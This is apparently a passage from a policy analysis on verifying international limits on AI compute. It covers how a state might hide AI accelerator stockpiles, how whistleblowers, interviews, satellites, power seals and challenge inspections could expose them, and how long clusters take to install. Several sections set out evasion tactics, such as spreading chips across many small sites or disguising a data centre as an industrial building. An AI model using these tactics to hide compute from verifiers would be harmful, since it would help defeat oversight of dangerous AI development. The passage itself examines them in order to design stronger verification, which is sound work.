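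At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. However, ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years. For chips that stay usable for ten years, a three-year delay would still leave verifiers time to act, unless the owner had already switched them on.

The sample contains only people whose reports succeeded. 73% of the cases happened in the United States, and most involved organisations with more than 10,000 employees. The sample therefore provides little evidence about how often a few dozen carefully chosen people in an authoritarian state would keep a secret. Beri and Baker also warn that famous cases may be unrepresentative.

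They recommend paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, as American financial regulators do, and offering anonymous reporting, witness protection and visas for foreigners. Paying a share of the penalty works when a court can fine a company, but a government that hides chips is unlikely to pay a fine, so the members of an agreement would need to set up a reward fund in advance. Ten percent of the value of 100,000 accelerators would be about $270 million, but a much smaller sum might be enough if it came with a safe home abroad.

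A whistleblower also needs a way to make contact. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) calls for secure and anonymous channels, but anonymous internet tools don't protect someone whose computer or office is under surveillance. Baker and colleagues suggest that states periodically send relevant employees to a building that the verifier controls. All visits would be the same length, so nobody watching from outside could tell who had talked.

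During these visits, interviewers could show employees the parts of their employer's declaration that concern their own work and ask whether those parts are accurate. People who agree to lie may contradict one another under questioning. For chips, useful people to interview would include purchasing managers, freight agents and the technicians who take servers out of data centres.

A state that hides a warehouse would also hide its staff, so the guards wouldn't be on the interview list. Interviews can therefore uncover a secret stock mainly through people who dealt with the chips earlier, while declared holders still had them.

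*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes research into lie detection, which Baker and colleagues decline to recommend because governments could abuse it. It also proposes sting operations, in which agents pose as a secret AI project and look for chip owners willing to sell or rent to them. A sting might expose a smuggler who has a full warehouse and wants customers, but it wouldn't work against a defence ministry that isn't selling.

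### From warehouse to working cluster

The other objection is that boxed chips do no harm until somebody installs them, and that installation is visible. Running 100,000 H100s takes about 128 megawatts for the servers, more power for cooling, and a lot of other equipment. The waits below are typical rough ranges for large projects, and shortages can lengthen them.

| What the owner needs | Usual wait | What the owner can do in advance |
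|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | One to five years, sometimes longer | Build it, or take over a site that has one |
| Generators or turbines | Months to rent, often years to buy new | Buy and store them |
| Transformers and switchgear | One to four years | Buy and store them |
| Cooling equipment | Six months to over a year | Install it, though outdoor units are visible |
| Network switches, cables and optics | Weeks to a year | Store them with the servers |
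| Technicians | Weeks to months | Employ them at a declared data centre |

If an owner started all this only after deciding to break an agreement, others would have years of warning. But most of the equipment can be stored in crates, as the chips can.

The best-known fast build is Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI set up in a former appliance factory in Memphis in 2024. NVIDIA said the site, with its 100,000 accelerators, took 122 days to build, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. xAI said doubling the cluster to 200,000 took another 92 days.

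The 19 days may somewhat overstate the speed. They end when training started, which may not have used all 100,000 chips, and the site's early grid connection was much too small for that many. The racks also arrived already assembled. But xAI was working in a city, under American law and with the press watching, whereas a government could prepare for years and practise on a smaller cluster.

A labour estimate gives a similar answer for boxed servers. Suppose two technicians need an hour to unpack, mount and connect each one. The 12,500 servers would take 25,000 hours of work, or about 12 days for 200 technicians on ten-hour shifts. Testing the network and replacing dead parts might add one to three weeks. Turning the warehoused servers into a working cluster would then take roughly three to five weeks with a prepared hall, and at least four months without one.

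Colossus also supports the objection, because outsiders noticed how it got its power. xAI brought in gas turbines to make up for the weak grid connection, and in 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American environmental group, published aerial thermal images showing that most of them were running. But xAI was not trying to hide the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government might power a secret site without the grid.

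### Watching empty halls

If preparing buildings in advance cuts the warning to a few weeks, verifiers could watch those buildings. An empty hall ready for 100,000 H100s already has its substation and rows of cooling equipment, so satellites can find it before any chips arrive, though they can't find the warehouse where the chips are stored.

There are also far fewer places to watch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. Visiting each one every quarter would take 2,000 inspections a year. By Baker's figures, the IAEA carried out about 2,900 in 2019 and 2020. The task looks manageable, although the number of data centres has grown since 2023 and factories with large power supplies would also need some attention.

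An agreement could require states to declare any building, even an empty one, with more than 10 megawatts of power and cooling suitable for servers. Inspectors could seal the main switches of an unused hall or leave a power meter with an alarm. A state that wanted to use its hidden chips would then have to break the seal or build another hall, and either would give a warning.

This could partly replace searching for the chips, at least for large stocks going into new halls. But chips can also go into halls that are already busy, or into many small buildings.

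### Busy halls and small sites

A data centre that is already running has a steady power draw, warm air above its roof and regular deliveries of servers. If its owner replaces old machines with stored accelerators that use the same total power, an outside observer would see almost no change. The swap can add considerable AI computing capacity. By their rated speed and power, H100s do about 1.8 times as much 16-bit work per watt as A100s, and replacing ordinary servers that do no AI work would add far more.

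If stored chips were installed in a hall that inspectors visit regularly, the inspectors would catch it because the new serial numbers wouldn't match the register. The danger is greater in halls that the state has declared as ordinary cloud computing or cryptocurrency mining, if inspectors rarely go in, though the owner would still have to fit a much faster network and probably better cooling. So the inspectors' list should include every large hall, whatever its owner says it is for.

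The owner could also divide the 12,500 servers among 125 sites, each holding 800 H100s and drawing about a megawatt. That is well below the 10 megawatts that satellites can reliably recognise. If training spread over many sites works as well as Harack and colleagues pessimistically assume, watching large halls isn't enough. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable.

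Spreading the chips out makes the operation harder to keep secret, though, because it takes more people. Small sites with eight staff each would employ 1,000 people across 125 sites, while one large site might manage with 150. If each person had a 0.2% chance per year of disclosing the operation, the chance of a leak over three months would be 39% with 1,000 people and 7% with 150. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that whistleblower programmes could still work against computing spread over small sites, where inspections would be less effective.

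Even a single large site might look ordinary for a while. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers how a state might hide enough hardware for a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. It finds that disguising the data centre as a normal industrial building is easier than putting it underground or underwater, because equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments and staff can come and go without raising suspicion. It adds that, once built, the disguised building may be easier to detect than an underwater site.

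### How late a warning can be

Whether a warning at switch-on is useful depends on how long the owner needs to run the chips. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s perform about 10²⁰ useful operations per second.

| Size of training run | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | under 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 28 hours |
| 10²⁶ operations | 12 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 116 days |

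Suppose analysts need three days to notice the heat and four to agree on what it means, and governments take another four to get inspectors into the building. The inspectors arrive on day 11, when a run of 10²⁶ operations is nearly over but one of 10²⁷ has more than three months left.

If observers notice the installation, they gain another three to five weeks, enough time to stop the 10²⁶ run before it would start. The deliveries, technicians and new cooling equipment are therefore more valuable signs than the heat.

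An owner who only wants to run an existing model, for example to do AI research, can use the chips from the first day and has no long training run for others to interrupt. Heat gives almost no warning of this kind of violation, so verifiers would have to find the chips in storage or catch them being installed.

### Demanding a look inside

A tip or a satellite picture rarely proves anything, so verifiers would need challenge inspections to follow it up. Under the older nuclear safeguards, the IAEA could request a "special inspection", but Baker found that governments widely considered this appropriate only when credible evidence of a violation already existed. The IAEA did not carry out a special inspection in Syria even after Israel bombed the suspected reactor.

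The Additional Protocols, agreements that many states accepted after the failure in Iraq, made access easier by letting inspectors visit nearly any location. At an undeclared site, inspectors normally begin by wiping surfaces for traces of nuclear material. A state that can't give access must try to satisfy them in another way, such as at a neighbouring location. Reaching a conclusion can still take a long time. For 2021, the IAEA said it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with such protocols for undeclared nuclear material or activities.

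Whether an inspection happens depends as much on voting rules as on the evidence. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, which isn't in force, an inspection would need the approval of at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. Yet no state asked for one in the convention's first 25 years, so making inspections easier to approve doesn't guarantee that states will request them.

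A reasonable standard for justifying a visit to a chip warehouse would be an address plus one piece of evidence that others can check. A photograph of a server's serial number would be especially useful. If the manufacturer confirms that it made the server and the state hasn't declared the server, the state has something specific to explain. An intelligence agency could forge the photograph or plant a server, so this evidence should justify a visit but not a penalty.

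Inspecting a commercial warehouse could require weaker evidence, because a visit takes a few hours and exposes few secrets, and inspectors could cover unrelated goods. Each state might therefore be allowed to make a few visits a year without giving a reason. American and Russian missile treaties set annual quotas of 10 to 28 inspections, although those inspections were of declared sites. Inspecting a military depot would still require stronger evidence, so a government might choose to hide chips there.

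Advance notice of an inspection is a bigger problem for chips than for nuclear material. Uranium can leave particles that inspectors find after the material has gone, and samples of such particles helped expose undeclared activities at three sites in Iran. Inspectors cannot tell from an empty warehouse whether it held accelerators the week before.

The Additional Protocols generally require 24 hours' notice for visits of this kind. A warehouse that fills one lorry an hour at each of 20 loading bays could ship all 329 loads in about 16.5 hours. Satellites or drones might see the convoy, but they would still have to follow it. If the owner had stored bare modules instead of servers, 15 lorries would be enough, and they could be gone in about an hour. Inspectors would therefore need the right to watch the exits, and search whatever leaves, from the moment they give notice.
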